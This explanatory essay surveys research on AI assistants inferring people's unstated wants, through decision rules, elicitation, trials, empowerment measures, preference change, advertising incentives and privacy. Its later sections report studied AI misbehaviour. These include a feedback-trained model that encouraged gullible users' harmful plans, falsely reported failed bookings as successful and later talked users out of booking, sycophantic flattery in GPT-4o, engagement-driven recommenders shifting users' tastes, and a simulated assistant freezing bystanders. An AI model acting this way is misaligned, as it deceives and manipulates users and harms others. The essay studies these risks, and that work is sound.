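The test should also reward a system for reporting uncertainty when the records don't show what someone wants. The woman with hearing loss could refuse ten dinners whether she liked company or preferred quiet. Suppose a group of people have identical records and half of them would want the dinners. One way to score a prediction is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person wants the dinners and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A system that gives everyone in the group a 50% chance of wanting the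 dinners scores 0.25, while one that gives everyone a 90% chance scores 0.41 on average.

The researchers could give the same records to experienced user researchers and compare their predictions with the system's. They could also ask a separate group of participants what would make dinners more enjoyable. If asking worked as well as months of monitoring, there would be little reason to monitor people.

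The interviews would help separate old wants from new ones, but would help less with people who gave up dinners so long ago that they no longer miss them.

The test should include some wants that are impossible to satisfy, such as following every word in a very noisy restaurant. A good system would recognise the want without promising to meet it. This ability needs its own score because LENS, the system that suggested new software to a cybersecurity company, sometimes overestimated what the company's tools could do.

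In a cheaper version, researchers could take old records, with people's permission, and ask a model to predict from data collected before a product's launch who would later use it. The model's training data would also have to end before the launch, since later data might reveal how popular the product became. The researchers would need to include products that failed, because otherwise a model that predicted success for everything would score well. Even then, some people would have bought the product because of its advertising, so this version would be worse than the trial at showing what they had wanted beforehand.

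## Should an AI ask, show, act, or widen the options?

An assistant that suspects a person wants something they haven't said can act on its guess, ask about it or say nothing. It can also let them try it, or give them more options without guessing which one they want.

### When to act on a guess

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing. LookOut, a Microsoft research program, used this rule to help people schedule meetings. It read a user's emails, estimated the chance that they wanted to put a meeting in their calendar, and chose the response with the highest average value given that chance.

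In a simple version of the rule, doing nothing is worth 0. Let p be the chance that the want is real, B the benefit of acting if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Acting is then worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is better than doing nothing when p is greater than L/(B + L).

For the woman with hearing loss, acting might mean buying captioning glasses with her money and accepting the next dinner invitation on her behalf. Suppose B is 10 and L is 30, because an unwanted purchase and a dreaded evening would be worse than missing a dinner she would have enjoyed. The assistant should then act only if p is above 75%. Her ten refusals without captions left p at 50%, so acting is worth 5 − 15 = −10.

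Asking is better if she always answers correctly. Suppose the interruption reduces her payoff by 2. She says yes half the time and gains 10, and otherwise says no and loses nothing more, so her average payoff from asking is 5 − 2 = 3.

But people may not admit what they want. If they admit it only 40% of the time, asking is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 0, which is no better than silence. The assistant would also learn little from a "no". Of 100 women like her, 50 would want the dinners, but only 20 of those would say so. The other 80 would say no, including 30 who want to go. If 10% of the women who don't want the dinners said yes out of politeness, the value of asking would fall to −1.5.

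The table shows the best response for each value of p, leaving out the polite answers.

| Best response | If people always admit the want | If they admit it 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say nothing | p below 20% | p below 50% |
| Ask | p from 20% to 93% | p from 50% to 78% |
| Act without asking | p above 93% | p above 78% |

This is why questions help less with unarticulated wants than with vague requests. Someone who asks for a flight to Rome and forgets to give a date usually knows the date, and LookOut's users usually knew whether they wanted a meeting in their calendar. With an unarticulated want, whatever kept the person quiet may also stop them from answering the question. The 40% figure is invented, and the real one probably varies a lot with the reason for the silence.

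The last row is worrying because it seems to imply that an assistant should be more willing to act without asking when people are less candid. But the calculation assumes that acting is worth 10 even to someone who would have denied the want. A woman who has spent years hiding her hearing loss might want captions and still be mortified when the glasses arrive, so B could be negative for her.

Horvitz also points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is concentrating, so the assistant should then need a higher p before acting. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long emails, because people needed time to read them. When it couldn't tell which day a meeting was on, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz called this "doing less", and it still seems good advice, given that the judges in HALO rejected far more responses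 for overstepping than for doing nothing.

### What questions can find out

Language models can be good at drawing out preferences that people have but struggle to describe. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some people answered open questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, and others judged examples the model made up. A comparison group wrote a short description of their preferences instead. The model then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

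The study had 388 participants. On a measure of how much and how quickly the predictions improved, the interviews scored higher than the written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons, although some of the differences could be due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

The email task shows why examples can work better than questions. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. The written descriptions made the model's predictions slightly worse than having no information. Of the three kinds of interview, only the one with examples clearly improved the predictions. People could evidently recognise an acceptable address but not state the rule they were using. But they had all seen email addresses before, and it is much harder to judge a description of an experience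 you have never had.

An assistant also has to notice that it should ask. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 500 simulated requests that each left out something crucial, and an AI judge scored how well the models asked for it. The average score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored below 10% because they almost never asked. The newest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%, so this behaviour can change quickly between generations. It can also be fragile. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, lowered its score.

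A higher score isn't always better. Sturgeon and colleagues note that experienced users may leave out a detail on purpose and prefer a reasonable assumption to a delay. The test also covers only vague requests, in which the user has already said roughly what they want.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that the user has never mentioned. In one example, a simulated user dislikes crowded or loud events but doesn't say so. The assistant can ask about such preferences while it helps with ordinary tasks. Later, an invitation to a crowded event arrives while the user is offline, and the assistant has to answer it alone.

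Wu and colleagues tested eight assistants with 20 simulated users, who had 284 hidden preferences between them. By default, the assistants handled 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks correctly. When the researchers told the assistants the relevant preference, they handled 82.5% to 96.7% correctly. The assistants could usually act on a preference once they knew it, but they rarely discovered it. Neither encouraging them to ask nor requiring a question in every session raised any assistant's score by more than 12 percentage points.

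When the researchers required the assistants to ask questions, seven of the eight asked about one per session, but only 6% to 10% of those questions matched a hidden preference. The simulated users always answered matching questions honestly, so the assistants failed because they asked about the wrong things. With real people, a question works only if it is about the right want and the person admits to it.

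If one question in twelve is useful and each burdens the user by 2 units, a useful answer must be worth at least 24 units to justify asking. An answer can be worth that much because an assistant can use it many times. Knowing that someone dislikes loud events, for example, could be useful every month for years.

Wu and colleagues made the test hard on purpose. They kept only preferences that a sensible assistant would go against if it didn't know them, and they wrote the ordinary tasks without reference to those preferences. Real users would probably leave more clues.

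### When there is no answer yet

A question can also fail because the person hasn't yet worked out what they want. Jo and colleagues named the Fantasia problem after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water, then falls asleep while it floods the room. They describe three ways an assistant can fail someone whose goal is still vague.

- **Premature execution** is finishing a task before the person has decided what they want from it.
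- **Anchoring** happens when an early suggestion limits what the person goes on to consider.
- **False satisfaction** is being pleased with a result that turns out to be bad for them, as when a student gets a solved problem sheet and learns nothing.

A survey taken straight after the conversation would miss false satisfaction, so Jo and colleagues suggest asking people again later and measuring how far their satisfaction has fallen.

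Training a model to hold longer conversations doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Jo and colleagues tested two such methods on realistic requests for help with writing, education and personal advice. CollabLLM often produced polished work before the user had made the main decisions. STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. Asking how long an essay should be, for instance, does little to help someone who doesn't yet know what they want to argue.

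Jo and colleagues propose that an assistant should estimate how far a person has got and match its help to that stage. With an essay, it might first offer several possible angles, and write a draft only once the person has an outline. It would show the person its estimate so that they could correct it or go back to an earlier stage. The researchers have not tested this proposal, and they acknowledge that some users would find the extra steps frustrating or paternalistic.

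Their argument also affects Horvitz's rule, in which p is the chance that a want is real. If the woman has never formed a view about captioned dinners, she has no want for p to describe. The assistant could instead estimate the chance that she would be glad of the dinners after trying them. She may have little idea of that herself, so asking her now would reveal little.

### Letting people try it

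A trial gives a person the missing option, so their next choices are evidence of what they want. The woman's ten refusals were no evidence of whether she likes company, because she had no captions. If she has captions and knows that they work, then under the same noisy-choice model the odds that she likes company are about 7 to 1 after she accepts one invitation and about 55 to 1 after she accepts two. Refusals would be equally strong evidence that she prefers quiet. Real choices would be weaker evidence, because people may accept out of politeness or curiosity, and the trial may change what they want.

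Trials also make mistakes less harmful. Suppose the woman borrows the glasses instead of buying them, and goes to a small dinner nearby that she can leave at any time. If this reduces the loss from a mistake from 30 to 3, the assistant needs to be only 23% sure before suggesting the trial, rather than 75%. At even odds, the trial is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, slightly more than a question she always answers correctly. Even if a fifth of the women who would come to want the dinners didn't realise it during the trial, it would still be worth 2.2.

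The assistant should still ask her permission, but that question is easier to answer because she can agree to borrow the glasses for an evening without knowing whether she will like them. She may refuse if she is embarrassed, though she might be willing to try them at home with her daughter first.

Some actions can't be reversed. If an assistant emails her friends to explain that she can't hear them, it can't make them forget. Jo and colleagues warn that acting prematurely becomes much more serious when assistants send messages or spend money. A trial can also be reversible in theory but awkward to end. A free month that turns into a paid subscription relies on people forgetting to cancel, so continued use would be poor evidence that they want it. It would be better for the trial to end unless the person chooses to continue.

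Trials work less well for large decisions. People cannot try having a child before committing to it, and a fortnight in a foreign city may feel more like a holiday than like living there.

### Keeping options open

Even a trial requires the assistant to guess what to offer. It could instead try to give the person more options and let them choose. In 1979, the economist David Kreps studied people who choose a set of options now, called a menu, and pick one of them later. People who aren't sure what they will want may prefer a larger menu, which Kreps called a preference for flexibility. The value of a menu M to such a person is

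V(M) = Σ_s P(s) max_{x∈M} u(x, s)

In this formula, s is one way the person's tastes might turn out, P(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is how much they would value option x in that case. The formula takes the value of the best option on the menu for each s, then averages those values.

Suppose that the woman now has good captions and is equally likely to want company or quiet on Friday.

| Her plans for Friday | Value if she wants company | Value if she wants quiet | Average |
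| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committed to staying at home | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Committed to the dinner | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Free to decide on the day | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Leaving the decision until Friday is worth 3 more than the better of the two commitments. An assistant that didn't know her tastes could reason the same way, treating each s as a hypothesis about her. It could ask the host whether she may decide on the day, instead of accepting or declining the invitation.

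However, the formula assumes that she will choose the best option when the time comes. If she has never heard of captions, or gave up on dinners years ago, she may stay at home even though going would now suit her better. The assistant also needs some idea of which options are worth adding, since an invitation to a second, identical dinner would add nothing to the value of her menu.

### Empowerment

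AI researchers have a related measure that doesn't require any estimate of what the person values. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens later. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, and it is usually written as

E(s) = max_{p(a)} I(A; S′ | s)

Here, s is the person's current situation, A is a series of actions they might take, and S′ is the situation they end up in. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which is how much knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the outcome. The formula uses the way of choosing actions, p(a), that makes I largest. If each series of actions always leads to the same situation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the person can reach, so someone who can reach four has 2 bits of empowerment and someone who can reach eight has 3.

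Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person to fit through, and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two useful ones.

They tested the idea with a simulated person surrounded by four heavy blocks. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. In some versions, the assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. In another, it tried to increase the person's empowerment instead.

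| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal was faster when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals. Without one, it sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal, making it unreachable. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about what they wanted. Increasing the person's empowerment avoided this problem because it didn't depend on a list of goals, which helps when the person may want something the assistant hasn't thought of.

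Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play a game that involved landing a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one also rewarded for a rough measure of empowerment. This second copilot made the craft slower and steadier, so it was easier to steer. Both copilots were rewarded for successful landings, so the experiment shows that empowerment can be a useful addition to a goal but not that it can replace one.

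When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing, because landing gives up every other place the craft could go. An assistant trained only to keep people's options open might similarly discourage them from accepting a job or getting married.

### Empowerment with language models

Counting every situation that a person could reach by writing is impractical, so Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use a shortcut for coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They argue that programmers have little influence over the result while typing predictable code, so the assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

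To create training examples, a language model reads part of an existing program and estimates how likely each next piece of text is. The method multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next three pieces have probabilities of 95%, 95% and 50%. The product is 95% after one piece, about 90% after two and about 45% after three, so the example stops after two.

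In tests with a simulated programmer, one small model succeeded more than twice as often with this training as with the best alternative. Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One had this training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to short suggestions.

| | With the training | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
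| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People may have preferred the trained assistant mainly because it interrupted them less. The study with real programmers didn't include an untrained assistant that made equally few, equally short suggestions, so it can't rule this out.

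This form of empowerment saves people effort and leaves the decisions to them, but it doesn't show them anything they hadn't considered. If an assistant learned to complete the woman's most predictable replies, it would learn to write her refusals to dinner invitations. To help with wants that people have never imagined, an assistant would have to suggest something unpredictable.

### When more options make things worse

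People sometimes do worse with more to choose from. In a 2000 experiment by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, shoppers could taste jams from a display of either 6 or 24. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display bought a jam, compared with 3% at the large one. But in 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero. In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues concluded that large choices are more likely to overwhelm people who are unsure of their preferences, as many people with unarticulated wants are.

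Jo and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with AI assistants, which can do so many things that people fall back on familiar requests. An assistant could make many options available but mention only one or two. It would then have to guess which ones the person wants to hear about, and widening the options was meant to avoid that guessing.

A new option can also remove something a person values. The woman can currently decline a dinner without offending anyone, because her friends know, or would readily believe, that she finds groups difficult. Once captions work well, her friends may take her refusals personally. A recovering gambler may have good reason to want a phone that can't run betting apps. Kreps's formula cannot represent either case, because in it adding an option never lowers the value of a menu. An assistant should therefore let people turn down an option altogether,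 and not keep bringing it back.

### Whose options?

Giving one person more control can leave someone else with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a small grid containing a user, an assistant and a bystander whom the assistant was not trying to help. The user and the bystander each had places to reach, and boxes could block their way. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random.

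| What the assistant could do | Assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment | Assistant trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The researchers had not trained the assistant to hinder the bystander. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. When it could freeze the bystander, it sometimes froze them whenever they tried to move near the user.

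Freezing was mainly a problem when the assistant was serving an inferred goal. Yang and colleagues think the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. When it aimed to increase the user's empowerment instead, its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

These percentages count any loss of empowerment, however small, so they don't show how much the bystanders lost. The grids were only five squares wide, which probably made people get in each other's way more than usual. But many real resources are just as scarce. Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves fewer for everyone else.

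The researchers also trained an assistant to increase the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. They tested it in 106 layouts where the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user did significantly worse at reaching their goals. This assistant gave both people equal weight, though the researchers acknowledge that no weighting is objectively correct. It also had to know what the bystander could do, which would be harder with a roomful of people.

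At a dinner, captions would help the woman take part in the conversation, but they would also turn everything her friends said into text. Some might speak less freely, especially if the device saved a transcript. An assistant that considered only her options would miss this, so it should suggest that she ask her friends before the trial begins.

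## What can go wrong when an AI acts on a want it has inferred?

A wrong guess about what someone wants does little harm if they can say no. The risks are more serious when an assistant changes what people want until its guess comes true, when its maker earns more from some guesses than others, and when a guess exposes a secret or misjudges someone unusual.

### Guesses that come true

Suppose an assistant wrongly concludes that the woman with hearing loss wants more company. It brings up dinners every week, praises her when she goes and stops recommending the novels she used to read in the evenings. After a year of this, she has come to like dinners, and the assistant's records make its original mistake look like a correct inference.

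Most methods for training AI systems cannot detect this mistake because they treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose a model in which preferences can change, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. At each step t, the world is in a state s and the person is in a frame of mind θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action a, which can affect both. The model gives the probability of each possible result:

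T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The value of the step is R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), so it depends on which frame of mind we use to judge it.

In one of their examples, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and values the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his old views. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten steps.

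| Who judges the ten steps | Total value |
| --- | --- |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 |

A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 0. We can't tell from the numbers alone that this is wrong. If Bob instead hated exercise until he got fit, the same numbers would describe influence that most people would welcome.

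Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for, and find a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if they end up approving |
| The person's at the start | They may be stuck with views they would have outgrown |
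| What the person's would have been without the system | The system can't help them improve on those views, and may still push them into something they come to hate |
| The person's at each moment, but the system must leave their preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often the system can only do nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring later effects | The system can't plan ahead, and clickbait still pays |
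| A version of the person that somebody has chosen as correct, such as a better-informed one | Somebody has to choose, and the person may still move away from that version |
| Every version the person could become, none of which may end up worse off than if the system did nothing | One objection is enough to block an action, so Bob's system can only do nothing |

A system can change people even when it serves only their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, but once he is a poet he will hate being one.

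The definitions fail for related reasons. A system that can change the preferences it is judged by may gain from doing so, while one that may not change them at all can't teach anyone to enjoy something new. The last definition is strict, but it is the most useful for unarticulated wants. Under it, an assistant could tell the woman once, in private, that captions exist, provided that hearing about them leaves her no worse off whether she likes company or quiet, but it could not buy her the glasses.

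### Experiments on influence

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examined how strong these incentives could be by simulating users whose tastes shifted with what a recommender showed them. One recommender looked only one step ahead, and another maximised long-term engagement. A third also maximised long-term engagement, but had to choose items that would have suited both the users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items.

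| Recommender | Score by users' tastes at the time | Score by their initial tastes | Score by their tastes after random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the safeguard | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it did so by drawing users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The safeguard largely prevented this, though it reduced engagement somewhat. The safeguard also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, which matters because a real company can't observe people's tastes directly.

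However, the researchers designed the simulation to reward changing people's tastes, and real users are more complicated than simulated ones. The safeguard also penalises good changes, because someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has moved away from their initial tastes too.

Language models can learn similar behaviour from user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from simulated users. In one task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Gullible users rated encouragement highly, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, in effect inferring and satisfying an unstated want for approval.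 It continued to behave well with everyone else.

The researchers tried two safeguards. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a ticket-booking task, where the model had learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, this filtering stopped the lying and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

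These users were simulated, but a milder version of the problem has since occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This is evidence that training on users' approval can reward flattery, but it doesn't show that the update changed what anyone wanted.

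### Evidence from real users

Studies of real people show that their attitudes can change after they use an AI system, but the size and cause of the change vary. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party identification did not detectably change.

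Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it, probably because it had led them to follow new accounts, which they kept following afterwards. This may also explain why an earlier study that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect. Political opinions are not quite the same as wants, but the result suggests that a trial that takes a product away does not necessarily return people to what they wanted before they had it.

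The system may not return to its earlier behaviour either. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a temporary campaign on an online platform. The recommender learned from how users reacted, and their engagement remained different after the campaign ended. If the woman with hearing loss tries captions for a month, her assistant could likewise treat that month as a guide to what she wants later. To end it properly, the assistant may therefore need to exclude the trial from what it learns.

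Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human.

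| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| No set topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the researchers assigned topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused much of the shift towards AI, but that does not prove they created a new want. In related experiments, people who talked to an AI for five minutes found it more supportive than they had expected, so some may have discovered that it could give them something they already wanted. The fall in the share who said they would choose a human is more worrying, although these were stated preferences rather than records of whom people turned to.

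Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI system could encourage people to contact other humans when a conversation becomes emotional, but they did not test this.

An assistant may not need to know much about someone to have such effects. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's AI remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile of each person from a survey, and the third's had no personal information. People felt closer to the AI as the days passed, at about the same rate in all three groups. Since everyone used an AI, the study can't show how their feelings would have changed without one.

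Some preferences are also fairly stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed people what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, but the result counts against the idea that using AI rapidly changes everything people want from it.

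Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue for a safeguard that limits how far a system may shift people's preferences, but their paper is theoretical. They also say the limit would be difficult to enforce, because people's answers depend on how a question is worded, and being asked can itself shape what they want. A company could partly allow for this by asking a randomly chosen group the same questions without giving them the assistant's suggestions.

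### Being glad afterwards

The woman who has come to love dinners might sincerely thank the assistant, but her thanks would not show that she had wanted them before. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Suppose you could become a vampire, and your friends who have done it all say that they love it and would never go back. They are judging by a vampire's values, but you have to decide with your own. Paul argues that having a first child can pose the same problem.

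Later approval can therefore mean that an experience met a standard the person already had, or that it gave them a new one. In 2019, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this to nudges, small changes in how options are presented that are meant to make people better off by their own judgement. If a nudge changes how someone judges, their judgements before and after may differ, and the aim leaves open which one should count.

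Another reason for caution is that being glad of a choice doesn't show it was the best one, as the philosopher Elizabeth Harman pointed out in 2009. A woman who had a child as a teenager may be glad she did, because she loves that particular child, but it may still have been better for her to wait. Similarly, someone may be glad of an assistant's suggestion because of the friends she made through it, even if she would have been just as happy without it.

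Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, replies that people can treat uncertainty about their future values like any other uncertainty. They can find out how the values of similar people changed, then give some weight to the values they have now and some to those they may have later. Suppose the dinners are worth −2 to the woman now and would be worth +4 to her after a year of going. If both views count equally, the dinners are worth +1. If her present view counts for 75%, they are worth −0.5. This approach makes the choice clearer, but somebody has to set the weights, and an assistant that set them itself could use them to justify a great deal of unwanted influence.

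Another reply is that people often change their values gradually and on purpose. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who try to learn to value something, such as a student who takes a music class hoping to come to love classical music. The student doesn't fully have the want yet, but is already working towards it. If the woman had been trying to enjoy company again before the assistant said anything, her later approval would be better evidence that it had helped with something she wanted.

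Paul's argument also matters little for many ordinary inferred wants, especially when the person has had the thing before. It is more troubling when an assistant suggests an AI companion to someone lonely, who can't easily know beforehand what life with one would be like.

### When the guesser has something to sell

If an assistant's maker earns money from what people buy, the assistant has an incentive to favour guesses that lead to sales, as well as guesses that win the person's approval.

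In the earlier example, buying the captioning glasses produced a gain of 10 if the woman wanted them and a loss of 30 if she didn't, so the assistant had to be more than 75% sure before buying them. Suppose the company also receives a commission that it values at 10, and gives its own gain the same weight as hers. If p is the probability that she wants the glasses, the assistant will now buy them when 10p − 30(1 − p) + 10 is above 0, which means when p is above 50%. If the company counts only the commission, the assistant will buy them however unlikely she is to want them. The obstetricians who earned more from caesareans had a similar conflict of interest, but an assistant could advise millions of people at once.

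In a paper published in December 2024, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge argue that companies are starting to build an "intention economy". Companies would sell access to what people are likely to want or decide next, whereas in the attention economy they sell access to what people are looking at now. In the abstract, reproduced in the Living Library's *Beware the Intention Economy*, Chaudhary and Penn say companies are already exploring ways to infer, forecast and ultimately manipulate people's plans, from choosing a hotel to choosing a political candidate.

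According to the University of Cambridge, language models could cheaply tailor their approach to a person's politics, vocabulary, age and even liking for flattery. In an example from Courthouse News, a model connected to a bidding network suggests a particular film to someone who may have said only that they were tired after work. The film company could pay to have the model treat that remark as a sign that the person wants to see its film. Galbraith similarly thought that producers created the demand they satisfied.

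Chaudhary and Penn acknowledged that much of this was still an aspiration. In Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), an economist also doubts that the intention economy is fundamentally new, and advertisers have long tried to predict purchases. But AI assistants make the old problem worse, because people tell them about plans and worries that they would never type into a search engine, and an assistant can respond to their objections.

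OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it had also launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Adults on the free and Go plans may see ads, but people on more expensive plans do not.

The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI tells advertisers that it selects ads using the current conversation and, if the user has turned on personalisation, some information from their other ChatGPT use. This is a limited form of what Chaudhary and Penn describe, because OpenAI decides what to offer people based on what they say they are trying to do.

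OpenAI also introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and sellers paid a fee on each sale. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several sellers offered the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they accepted payment inside ChatGPT.

Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to help choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or sexual orientation to choose ads. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertising. Having no ads removes one conflict of interest, but a company that sells subscriptions still benefits when people use its assistant more.

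OpenAI's main safeguard is to keep ads separate from answers. It labels the ads and says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, advertisers don't receive users' conversations, and users can turn off personalisation or delete the data used for targeting. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported that ads did not appear in temporary chats at launch.

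Some evidence suggests that it matters whether ads are labelled and kept separate from answers. In a 2024 experiment with 179 people, Brian Jay Tang and colleagues put ads inside a chatbot's answers. Participants struggled to notice the ads and rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and less trustworthy. This supports clear labels, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's version works. Independent testers could send the same requests from accounts with and without ads, and check whether the answers encourage people to buy different things.

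Even with a perfect separation, the assistant's questions could help target ads. Suppose the assistant asks the woman what she dislikes about restaurants because it is trying to help. Her answer could then determine which ad appears below and make her a more valuable audience, even though the ad had no influence on the question. If the company later rewarded the assistant for advertising revenue, the assistant could learn to ask more such questions.

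### When the guess is private

A correct guess can do harm even if nobody profits from it. Suppose the woman has hidden her hearing loss from her family for years and shares a tablet with them. An advertisement for captioning glasses could reveal it, and this could happen more often as the assistant gets better at inferring wants.

Retailers faced the risks of acting on inferred wants long before language models. In 2012, the journalist Charles Duhigg reported that the American chain Target had used purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion, to estimate which customers were pregnant. The company worried that customers would be upset if they realised this, so it mixed coupons for baby products with offers for unrelated things, such as lawnmowers. The mix made the coupons less unsettling but also made it harder for women to discover what Target had inferred about them.

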